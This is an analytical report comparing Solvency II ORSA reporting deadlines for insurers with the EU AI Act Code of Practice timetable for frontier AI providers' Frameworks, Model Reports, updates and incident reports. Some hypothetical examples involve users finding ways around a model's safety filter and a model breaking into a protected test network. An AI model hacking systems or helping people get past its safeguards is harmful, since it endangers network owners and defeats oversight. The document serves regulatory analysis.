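The main criticism of the event trigger is that insurers write their own triggers and can then judge a change not significant. They have a motive to do so because an assessment showing a weaker solvency position makes it harder to defend a dividend or an expansion plan. In its 2021 statement, EIOPA let insurers decide whether to carry out a non-regular ORSA and said they "might" discuss it with their supervisor. Even insurers willing to carry one out could find the test unclear. The actuaries' association asked whether insurers should decide from scenarios or by comparing past forecasts with what had happened, and EIOPA did not answer this in the final statement.

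The usual reply is that a supervisor can examine the insurer's ORSA policy and demand an assessment. Belgium's request in 2020 shows that this can work, because it covered every insurer, including any that considered the pandemic insignificant. Ireland's supervisor also intervened in November 2020, reviewing the pandemic's effect on certain lines of business and asking the insurers it surveyed what stress tests they had run and how they were using the results.

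But supervisors could have made a similar request about an insurer that had quietly accepted worse reinsurance terms only if they had learned of the change in some other way. The reply to the criticism is therefore convincing for market-wide shocks but much weaker for changes inside one company.

Written triggers can reduce the problem if supervisors insist on good ones. In its circular *Evaluation interne des risques et de la solvabilite (ORSA)* (2022), the National Bank of Belgium asks for a non-exhaustive list of triggers, so an insurer cannot argue that an event does not count just because it is not listed. The circular also mentions that external factors can cause significant change. But its examples are still the ones from EIOPA's 2015 list, and none of them would have directly matched the pandemic that began two years before the circular.

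Supervisors could also agree on numerical thresholds instead of letting insurers choose their own. The actuaries' survey found that some countries had such thresholds for insurers in difficulty. In one approach, insurers test each quarter how severe a shock would push their solvency ratio down to 150% and then 125%. Other countries used thresholds of 150%, 120% or 100%, and the association saw little convergence. These thresholds concern recovery from low capital, but a supervisor could also use them to decide when an ORSA is due.

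### Inflation, interest rates and war in 2022

The shocks of 2022 were harder to fit into an event trigger because inflation, unlike Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, had no clear date. Euro area inflation had already reached about 5% by the end of 2021, and it passed 10% in the autumn of 2022. The European Central Bank began raising interest rates in July 2022. It is unclear how many insurers performed a non-regular ORSA in response. EIOPA had intended its 2021 recommendations to apply to similar situations too, so supervisors could expect insurers to consider continuously whether they needed one.

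Rising interest rates could make an insurer look safer while adding a new risk. Take a simplified life insurer with bonds worth €1,000 million and obligations worth €900 million, so its own funds are €100 million. Suppose each percentage point on interest rates reduces the value of the bonds by 7% and of the obligations, which run for longer, by 9%. After a rise of two points:

- the bonds are worth €860 million;
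- the obligations are worth €738 million;
- own funds are €122 million.

A trigger that required a fall in the solvency ratio would probably not apply. But customers can now earn more elsewhere. If 30% of them cash in their policies at the old value, the insurer pays out €270 million to remove obligations worth only €221 million. Its own funds fall to about €73 million, and it has to sell bonds at a loss to raise the cash.

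For motor and liability insurers, the danger of inflation was that old claims would cost more to settle. An insurer that expects to pay €300 million in claims, on average four years from now, will pay about €338 million if costs rise three percentage points a year faster than it assumed. No single month's inflation figure would look like a significant change. The insurer could catch the problem with a trigger that compares inflation with the assumption in its last ORSA, for example a gap of more than two percentage points for three months in a row.

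Under the Belgian circular, insurers should also submit an ORSA report within six months of the date of the figures they used. For an assessment based on figures from 31 March 2022, the last day would have been 30 September, 218 days after the invasion. The limit prevents insurers from submitting reports based on very old figures, but it allows a long wait after a sudden shock.

### What the new macroeconomic analysis would change

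The economic subjects that Directive (EU) 2025/2 adds to the ORSA from January 2027 fit recent shocks well. Insurers faced a pandemic and a fall in market indices in 2020, then inflation and higher interest rates in 2022. The analysis would cover the war in Ukraine mainly through its effects on prices and markets. The directive also adds a check on payments to policyholders under stress, which covers life insurers whose customers leave when interest rates rise.

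The directive's main benefit would come before a shock. An insurer that had estimated the cost of 10% inflation in its autumn 2021 ORSA could have compared events with that estimate throughout 2022, and its board could have agreed in advance what level of inflation would require a new assessment. Insurers should already have covered much of this, because EIOPA's guidelines expect them to consider external factors, but the directive makes it harder to leave out.

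However, it does not define a significant change or set a number of days for responding to one. An insurer could write a good analysis of pandemics every autumn and still take months to update it after an outbreak in January.

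## What must an AI provider assess and submit before a model reaches the EU market?

Under the AI Act, a company that develops an AI model and places it on the EU market, called a provider, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the test for systemic risk. A provider that has signed the Code's safety chapter must also confirm a Framework, complete a full risk assessment and, normally by the day of release, give the AI Office a Model Report. The provider may release the model once it has completed these steps, without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

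### Notifying the Commission before training starts

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which also binds companies that have not signed the Code, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. In practice, the condition is a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training.

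Companies usually know long before training ends whether they will pass this threshold, because they reserve the computing power in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask a provider to estimate the total computing power before it starts the pre-training run, in which a model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then, before there is a model to test. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

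The estimate must include the computing power used for later fine-tuning and for creating private synthetic training data. It can leave out computing power used for safety evaluations or failed experiments. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a model estimated at 8.0 × 10^24 operations could need 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A provider whose estimate is below it must therefore keep tracking its use of computing power and notify the Commission if the expected total passes the threshold.

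The notification contains little information about the model's risks. It gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider reached it. The AI Office learns, perhaps half a year ahead, that a powerful model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do. If the provider contests the classification, it should also submit the benchmark results that it has or expects.

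Contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties, and the guidelines set no fixed deadline for the Commission to answer. A provider that sends its arguments in September for a March release would be unwise to stop preparing while it waits.

### When the Framework is due

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. Samwald and colleagues define "confirmed" as having the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. Under Measure 1.4, the company has five business days after confirmation to give the AI Office the Framework.

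Suppose two companies without a Framework both plan to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027. Company A finds on 1 September 2026 that its training run will need 3.0 × 10^25 operations. Company B expects to need only 8.0 × 10^24. On 25 January 2027, it decides on extra training that will add 3.0 × 10^24 and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The table gives the last permitted day for each step, assuming both companies notify the Commission on the last permitted day.

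| Step | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the Commission | 15 September 2026 | 8 February 2027 |
| Confirm the Framework | 13 October 2026 | 15 February 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Framework | 20 October 2026 | 22 February 2027 |
| Release the model and submit the Model Report | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Submit the full Model Report, if delayed | 22 March 2027 | 22 March 2027 |

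Company A must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notification. For company B, four weeks would end on 8 March, a week after release, so it must instead confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release. Any company releasing on 1 March must therefore do so by 15 February. The AI Office learns of company A's model 167 days before release but of company B's only 21 days before, and it may have just one week to read company B's Framework.

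These deadlines matter mostly for newcomers. A provider with a Framework already in force will probably have met both before it starts training a new model, although it may have to update the Framework for that model.

### Lighter tests during training

A provider that has signed the Code must assess a model's risks throughout development. Much of this work is lighter-touch evaluation at trigger points that the provider has chosen and justified in its Framework. These evaluations can be automated, and they don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full assessment, which require evaluations to be reproducible and evaluators to try hard to bring out everything the model can do. Depending on the results, the provider may test more widely or start a full assessment early (Measure 1.2).

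A provider's choice of trigger points can leave long gaps between tests. Suppose a pre-training run takes 96 days at a steady pace, and from day 12 the provider tests the model each time the computing power used has doubled. The tests fall on days 12, 24, 48 and 96, so the last gap is half the run. Testing every 12 days would take eight tests instead of four, which seems like little extra work if they are automated. Training after the main run can add abilities with much less computing power, so it is sensible to include triggers based on time or stage of development as well.

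Signatories to the Code of Practice must justify their trigger points to the AI Office, describe in the Model Report how they decided to go ahead, and keep records of key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them. Martino Lena (2026) therefore overstates the problem for signatories in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, which argues that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety but that nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. The paper is more convincing when it points out that providers still partly set the criteria themselves and that the AI Office can't easily compare them.

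### The full assessment before release

Before release, a signatory has to complete a full assessment in four steps:

- identify the systemic risks that the model could cause;
- analyse each of them, including by testing the model;
- decide whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in the Framework;
- if they are not, add safety or security measures and assess the risks again.

The provider can reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The Code suggests that 20 business days are enough to evaluate most risks with most methods. Company A could test its model from 18 January to 12 February and use the remaining two weeks to analyse the results and finish its Model Report. If the tests revealed a weak safeguard, and company A needed a week to fix it and then had to repeat all the tests, testing would last until 19 March and the company would have to postpone the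 release.

Independent external evaluators normally have to test the model too. A provider may go ahead without them if it can't find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. For external tests to begin on 18 January, company A would have to open such a call by mid-December.

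Company B is in a much worse position. It has 25 business days between 25 January and its planned release, and a public call could take 20 of them. It could write a Framework in three weeks, but it could hardly do the required testing in time. It would probably have to delay the release, unless it had already been testing the model thoroughly for its own reasons.

### The Model Report and the permitted delay

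Under Measure 7.2, the provider has to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. It also has to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. Suppose a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the provider relies on a filter that blocks such requests. The list should then include someone finding a reliable way around the filter. If this happens after release, the provider has to update the report. A vague list would make it easier for the provider to argue later that nothing relevant had changed.

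Measure 7.7 requires the provider to give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, without redactions unless national security laws require them. A provider can therefore submit the report on the same day customers start using the model. The report includes test results and sample outputs, which even specialists would need time to check.

Besides reading the report, the AI Office encourages providers to cooperate informally during training, according to the European Commission. The Commission can also evaluate the model itself. Informal cooperation and evaluations both require staff. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face these obligations and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

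A signatory may also submit the Model Report up to 15 business days late, "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". For a release on 1 March 2027, this moves the deadline to 22 March. The AI Office must consider the signatory to be acting in good faith, and the signatory must send an interim report without delay. This interim report has to contain:

- the justification, the conditions under which it would fail, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
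- any information about material changes in the wider risks, such as a new training method that other developers could copy.

The interim report can leave out the test results, the sample outputs and any reports from external evaluators. The AI Office may therefore have the provider's conclusions for three weeks without most of the evidence behind them. The provider must still finish the full assessment before release, but the AI Office could do little to check this until the full report arrived.

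The Code doesn't specify how a provider finds out whether the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, or how many days "without delay" allows. A careful provider would ask the AI Office before release and send the interim report on release day.

### When a release counts as a new model

The Model Report is due when the provider first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. Supply includes access through a programming interface, a download or a free chatbot and, in some cases, use inside the company. If a provider launches in the United States in March and in the EU in April, the report is normally due in April.

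The European Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and that all later work on it by the same provider belongs to the same model, regardless of version number. If a provider trains its March model further and releases the result in June under a new name, it has changed an existing model. If it starts another large pre-training run, the result is a new model that needs its own notification and Model Report.

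If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines the justification in its Model Report, it has to complete a full assessment and update the report before making the change available. But it doesn't have to notify the Commission again, so a company that keeps improving a model from one pre-training run could release much more capable versions without giving the early warning that a new run would require.

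The guidelines are less clear about a smaller model that a provider trains on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. They mention distillation as one reason why it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. They also let the provider leave the computing power that went into the larger model out of the smaller one's total. The smaller model might therefore stay below the threshold if it counts as a separate model, but share the larger model's obligations if it counts as part of that model.

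Another company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power. For company A's model, this would be more than 1.0 × 10^25 operations. If the other company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large at present. The test doesn't apply to company A, which could increase the computing power by half and still have the same model.

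Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Because the definition of a model is broad and the Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, a literal reading would let a provider release a greatly improved version of an older model on 1 March 2027 and still have five months to comply. The Commission might not accept this for a version with very different abilities, and a signatory would find it hard to reconcile with its commitment to assess changes before release.

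### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Many releases are smaller or cheaper versions of a model that the provider has already assessed. The Code has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply, and the provider has to check them separately for each risk:

- it doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
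- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- there is no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could be expected to materially increase the risk.

A model that meets these conditions doesn't need external evaluators for the risk in question, which can save several weeks. The provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates after release too. It still has to submit a Model Report by release day and explain in it why the model qualifies.

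A provider can use its own earlier model as the reference once it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has received the Model Report. So if company A delayed its report until 22 March, it apparently couldn't use its March model as the reference for a smaller model released on 15 March. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference without a Model Report, as long as the provider has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This exception is lenient, but few leading models in 2027 are likely to score low enough to use a model from early 2025 as their reference.

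If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. That is a long time if the model lost its status because of a newly discovered danger in a model people are already using, but the general duty to update a Model Report when its justification fails may require the provider to act sooner.

### How providers have used the deadlines so far

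Little is publicly known about how often providers have submitted Model Reports on release day or used the interim report. A signatory may have to publish a summary of the results of its assessment and its safeguards, but the summary doesn't have to include the date the AI Office received the report. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could show which models it knows about but not necessarily when it learned of them.

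Experience from the first year is a weak guide because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories that did not implement every commitment immediately would not count as having broken the Code until August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code, according to Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026).

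The best-documented contacts with the Commission concern access to models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but they had not agreed on access. Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected partners, which Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* treats as the kind of staged access that the guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends.

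The Decoder reports that European authorities had very little insight into Mythos at the time, and it doesn't mention a Model Report. The Code would have required a report by then if Anthropic had supplied Mythos to a customer in the EU as a new model, but no report was due yet if all of its partners were elsewhere.

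## What obliges a provider to report again after release?

A provider that has signed the Code must update its Model Report when it has good reason to think that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions. It must reassess its Framework at least every 12 months. Serious incidents have separate reporting deadlines of two to 15 days.

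### Events that undermine a Model Report

Measure 7.6 requires an update if the provider has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, give five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the provider listed in the report as ending the justification has occurred;
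- the model's capabilities, tendencies or access to resources have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing power for each answer;
- people's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed or will change materially;
- a serious incident or a near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't) has involved the model or a similar one;
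- other developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a much better test method or evidence that the old test results don't carry over to real use.

Whether a provider has "reasonable grounds" for an update depends on its evidence, not on what its managers believe. If staff have watched a model write working attack code, the provider has grounds even if its board still thinks the model is harmless.

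"Materially" is more open to dispute, and the Code's glossary doesn't define it. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests at release, and users then find a trick that cuts this to 97%. Three times as many dangerous requests get through, but the provider could argue that its safety margin allows for this. It couldn't make that argument if it had written in its Model Report that the justification fails when the filter blocks less than 98%.

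These examples cover outside events much better than EIOPA's 2015 list for insurers. For instance, a provider that learns of a serious incident with a rival's comparable model may have to update its own report, even if nobody has misused the provider's model.

### How soon the update is due

The Code sets no number of days for most updates. The provider "should" complete them within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The insurers' standard, "without any delay", is about as vague but sounds more urgent. A provider that never looked for problems would rarely become aware of any, so these updates depend on its duties to monitor the model after release and to test it at trigger points.

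The rule for deliberate changes is much stricter because the provider must finish the assessment and the updated report before releasing the changed model. This makes sense because the provider chooses when to upgrade a model, but not when it discovers something new about one that people are already using.

Under Measure 7.7, the provider must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office should normally have the first Model Report by release day, but an updated report only has to be complete by the time the upgrade is released. The AI Office may therefore receive it a few days after customers start using the upgrade.

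A provider may also submit an update up to 15 business days late, on the same conditions as for a first report. But this extra time is meant to help a provider place a model on the market, so a provider that had only discovered a problem would find the delay hard to justify.

Whatever the trigger, the updated report must cover everything the original had to cover, use the results of a full assessment, and include a log of what has changed and why. The Code does not provide for a partial update like the one EIOPA accepted from insurers in 2021. But the provider can again reuse earlier work, so an update about one risk can be much quicker to produce than the original report.

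### The six-monthly update and its exceptions

The six-monthly duty applies only to a provider's most capable models on the market. An older model can drop out of this group while millions of people still use it, and from then on only the event triggers apply to its Model Report. A provider can also skip the update for one of its most capable models if:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources have not changed since the AI Office last received the report or an update;
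- it will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk.

The exception for unchanged models greatly weakens the six-month duty. A model can stay the same while its circumstances change, for example because users share a new way to get past its safeguards. That event may require the provider to update its report, but the six-month date alone doesn't oblige it to review the report.

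The six-monthly update is most useful when small changes add up. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, and four upgrades raise this by three percentage points each. The provider might reasonably judge each upgrade too small to undermine its justification for accepting the risk. After six months, it has to assess a model that succeeds at 52%, and it may no longer find the risk acceptable.

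The exception for an upcoming model spares the provider from writing two large reports within a few weeks. But the Code doesn't address what happens if the provider skips an update and then postpones the release. On a cautious reading, the exception ends and the update is overdue.

### Checking the Framework

Under Measure 1.3, a provider must assess its Framework every 12 months, counting from the release of the model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or its own compliance with it. The Code's examples of such grounds are:

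- a material change in how the provider develops models, if it can foresee that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable;
- serious incidents or near misses likely to indicate that the risks of at least one model are unacceptable;
- a material change in the risks of at least one model, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

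The assessment has two parts. In the adequacy part, the provider checks whether its rules suit the risks of its models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. In the adherence part, it lists every breach of its rules since the last assessment, gives the reasons, and sets out what it must do to keep following them. If it sees a risk of future breaches, it must plan how to prevent them.

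A provider can have an adequate Framework but not follow it. For example, the Framework might require external experts to test every major upgrade, and the provider might have released two without that testing. An honest adherence assessment would reveal this failure, which can't be seen from reading the Framework.

If the assessment shows that the Framework is out of date, the provider must update it "without undue delay" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. Measure 1.4 mentions only the Framework and its updates. A provider that found its Framework adequate, or found breaches but left the Framework unchanged, would apparently not have to send the assessment unless the AI Office asked for it. Insurers, by contrast, must report every ORSA to their supervisor, even if the results are reassuring.

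### Deadlines after a serious incident

A serious incident has already caused harm, so the AI Office needs some facts quickly. Under Measure 9.3, how long the provider has to report depends on the kind of harm. That period starts when the provider learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was directly or indirectly involved.

| Harm | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
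| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code refers here to days and elsewhere to business days, so weekends presumably count. Providers may take longer only "in exceptional circumstances".

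A provider has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. This is probably because an attack or a power failure can still be spreading, and a quick warning may help the authorities contain it. An earlier draft of the Code supports this reading, because it tied the acceptable delay to how serious an incident was, whether it was still going on and whether others could respond to it.

The initial report covers when the incident happened, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, and the provider's response and recommendations. The root cause analysis can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the provider must send a further report at least every four weeks, and it must send a final one within 60 days after resolving it. An incident counts as resolved only once the provider has, among other things, assessed and reduced the related systemic risks.

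An incident report explains what went wrong, but it doesn't replace an update to the Model Report, in which the provider has to explain whether it still considers the model's risks acceptable. An incident can also be a reason to assess the Framework early, so one cyberattack could lead to an incident report, a Model Report update and a Framework assessment.

### Company A from May to September 2027

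In the example from the previous section, company A released its model on Monday 1 March 2027. Assume it submitted the full Model Report that day, and that the report relied partly on tests showing that the model could not break into well-protected computer networks.

On Monday 10 May, an employee prompts the model in a new way, and it breaks into a well-protected test network. By Friday her colleagues have repeated the result. The model hasn't changed since March, but the assessment now looks materially inaccurate, so company A must update its report.

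If the provider repeats all its tests, testing could last from 17 May to 11 June, ignoring public holidays. The provider might then confirm the updated report on 25 June and submit it by 2 July, 53 days after the finding. If it repeats only the cyber tests, it might confirm the report on 4 June and submit it by 11 June, 32 days after the finding. The Code doesn't settle whether either period is "a reasonable amount of time".

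While Company A writes its updated report, Measure 1.2 also requires it to continuously take its findings into account in its safeguards, for example by blocking more hacking requests that same week. But it doesn't have to tell the AI Office about the finding until it submits the report.

If a customer had used the same technique in a serious attack on a real company, and company A had learned of this on 10 May, the initial incident report would have been due by Saturday 15 May.

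Company A wants to let the model operate programs on customers' computers from Thursday 15 July. Because this could make hacking much easier, it undermines the justification in the company's Model Report, and the company must complete a full assessment before releasing the tool. It can reuse results from June that still apply, but it has to test the model again with the tool. If it confirms the updated report on 14 July, it may release the tool the next day and send the report as late as 21 July, six days after customers get the tool.

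Covering both the May finding and the July upgrade in one report would save Company A work, but the AI Office might not learn of the finding until 21 July, 72 days after it. The AI Office could reasonably object that the May update should not be delayed until a product launch.

By 1 September, six months after the original report, company A has already sent an update with the results of a full assessment. The Code doesn't state whether such an update restarts the six months, but the most natural reading is that it does, because "at least every six months" limits the gap between reports. The next update would then be due by 21 January 2028. The table shows what would have been due on 1 September if company A had sent no update since March.

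| Situation | Update due on 1 September? |
| --- | --- |
| The model has not changed | No |
| Company A has made several small upgrades | Yes |
| Company A has made small upgrades and will release a more capable model on 20 September | No |
| Company A has made small upgrades and will release a more capable model on 15 October | Yes |

The yearly Framework assessment is due by 1 March 2028. The May finding might bring it forward, especially if company A missed the capability before release because of its testing rules.

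### Where the six-month interval came from

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until 15 January 2025, contained more six-monthly duties than the final Code. It would have required providers to reassess their models at least every six months while the models were in use, and to check every six months whether their Framework was adequate. Six months after each release, providers would also have had to check whether they had followed the Framework.

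The draft also suggested indicators of compliance. Every six months, providers would rerun all the tests relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those relevant to lower tiers. A provider with 40 tests in the first group and 60 in the second would rerun 70 each time, or 140 a year.

Microsoft objected to the six-monthly reports on adequacy and adherence in a two-page critique, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which the German economics ministry received in February 2025. The critique doesn't name its author, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, shows that it came from Microsoft's German subsidiary. Microsoft called the reports "not risk-based" and argued that they would divert safety engineers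 and researchers into producing redundant documents. It wanted providers to report updates only when a major shift in a model's risks required it.

The objection has some merit. Under a fixed date, a provider must give a model that has barely changed the same attention as one that has improved enormously, whether the half-year was quiet or dangerous. However, Microsoft's alternative would let the provider judge when a shift was major, and the insurers' event trigger has the same weakness.

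The experts who drafted the Code had already explained that they wanted fixed dates as clear milestones because a duty to assess "continuously" was too generic. They also wrote in the draft that a periodic reassessment should pick up developments such as gradual changes in the data that the model encounters, progress in testing methods and lessons from incidents. Like the inflation of 2022, these can build up without a clear trigger.

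### What changed in the third draft and the final text

LexisNexis reports that the third draft, published on 11 March 2025, dropped the performance indicators (LexisNexis (2025) describes a shift towards results and away from prescriptive rules). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited comments until 30 March, and Microsoft sent the German ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April. This time it did not repeat its complaint about six-monthly reports. It objected to two other duties:

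- an adequacy assessment for each model, due four weeks after the provider notified the Commission;
- tracking, documenting and reporting near misses.

Microsoft's argument against the early assessment was stronger than its argument against six-monthly reports. Four weeks after notification, a provider has often not finished training the model, so it would have to describe risks that it could not yet test. Six months after release, the provider has test results and has seen how people use the model.

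Other companies and campaigners disagreed about the third draft as a whole. Twelve European digital associations considered its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* that large technology companies had structural advantages early in the drafting. The European Commission (2025) planned dedicated workshops for AI developers and additional ones for civil society.

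The final text kept the six-month interval but attached it to a different duty:

| Duty | Second draft | Final Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reassess a released model | At least every six months | At least every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions |
| Send the AI Office an updated Model Report | No fixed interval | At least every six months, for the same models |
| Check the Framework's adequacy | At least every six months | At least every 12 months |
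| Send the AI Office that check | Within five business days | Only the updated Framework |
| Report serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Report near misses | Encouraged | Only as data connected to a serious incident |

Providers won a longer interval between Framework assessments and avoided having to report near misses separately. In return, they accepted fixed deadlines for reporting incidents and a six-monthly deadline for submitting Model Reports. It is unclear how much Microsoft's submissions influenced these terms.

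The final Code's longer interval between adequacy checks can leave a provider relying on an almost year-old forecast of its own models in the last weeks before a new assessment. In the second draft, each check covered the next nine months and the following one was due after six, so successive checks overlapped by three months. In the final Code, each check covers 12 months and the following one can come 12 months later, so the overlap can disappear.

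### What six-monthly updates cost

Microsoft gave no estimate of how many hours the six-monthly reports would take. It also opposed a suggestion that providers commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours.

The Code gives 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations. As a rough estimate, a provider that used six evaluators full-time for that long, twice a year, would need 240 working days of their time for each model, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. Report writing, computing power and external evaluators would add to the cost, while reusing earlier results would reduce it.

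This is a small amount of money for a company that can afford to train a model on the scale of company A's. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger problem. In its April 2025 paper, Microsoft argued that few external experts can assess such risks, and an evaluator repeating old tests in September can't examine the next model. Repeat testing is easiest to justify when the model has changed, so the exception for unchanged models partly addresses Microsoft's objection.

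Small and medium-sized providers may also include less detail in their Model Reports. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler than the first drafts, but still wanted the Commission to improve the vague testing duties and cut the paperwork considerably.

### Whether the Code has changed since July 2025

The Code doesn't appear to have been revised since publication. In August 2026, the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* still had the original wording of the opening measures, including the start of the rules for updating Frameworks.

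In a statement on the same page, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to present a procedure for updating it. They suggested regular reviews, for instance every two years, and emergency updates with immediate effect in very rare cases. They also wanted the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as AI develops. If the Commission reviewed it every two years, the first review would fall in July 2027, between company A's first update and its six-month date.

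The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models mainly clarify which models and companies the rules cover. They also treat a provider's later improvements as part of the same model, which brings most upgrades under Measure 7.6. The AI Office could clarify the vague time limits without waiting for a revision of the Code, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance. It could, for example, state that a provider should normally finish an update within 30 business days of a serious finding and send a short warning within five.

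## How out of date can each report become?

The rules let an insurer's ORSA become much older than an AI developer's Model Report. But an insurer's supervisor also receives figures every quarter, and a warning if the insurer runs short of capital, while the AI Office receives no regular figures of this kind. A report on AI also loses its value sooner than one on an insurer, because by recent measurements, leading AI models can complete tasks about three to four times as long after six months, and eight to 17 times as long after a year.

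### The two timetables side by side

The table compares the ORSA with the two documents that signatories of the Code's safety chapter write.

| | Insurer's ORSA | Model Report | Framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar deadline | At least once a year (from 30 January 2027, every two years for small, non-complex insurers and some captives) | At least every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions | Assessment at least every 12 months |
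| Event trigger | Significant change in the risk profile | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the provider's compliance with it |
| Time to act after the event | "Without any delay" | "A reasonable amount of time" | No stated limit for the assessment |
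| Pre-release requirement | None | Full assessment and, normally, the report itself | Confirmed Framework at least two weeks before release |
| Submission limit | Two weeks after concluding the assessment | Release day, or five business days after confirming an update; up to 15 business days' delay to help a release | Five business days after confirmation |
| Who decides that the trigger has occurred | The insurer, under its own ORSA policy | The provider | The provider |

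Since the firm makes the first judgement in every column, it matters what else the authority receives between reports.

### How old an insurer's figures can get

The figures in an ORSA are already old when the supervisor receives them. In the earlier example of an acquisition, the ORSA that the board approved in October 2025 used the balance sheet of 31 December 2024. Without the acquisition, the supervisor would not have received the next report until late October 2026, when the figures in the previous one would have been almost 22 months old.

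The supervisor can accept this because the insurer must check its capital position more often. An insurer that holds exactly its SCR should have a 99.5% chance of absorbing the coming year's losses. Under Article 102 of the Solvency II directive, the insurer must calculate its SCR in full at least once a year and monitor both its own funds and the SCR on an ongoing basis. If its risk profile has moved significantly away from the assumptions behind the last calculation, it must recalculate without delay.

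Article 138 also requires the insurer to inform its supervisor immediately when it observes that it no longer meets the SCR, or that it might fail to meet it within the next three months. After a breach, the insurer has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan for approval. It normally has six months to restore its capital or reduce its risks, and the supervisor can extend this by three months.

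Suppose an insurer has an SCR of €200 million and own funds of €205 million, which are shrinking by €5 million a month. It still meets the SCR, but it has to warn its supervisor now because its own funds would be down to €190 million in three months. If a market fall on 10 March 2027 instead cut its own funds to €190 million, its recovery plan would be due by 10 May and it would have to meet the SCR again by 10 September.

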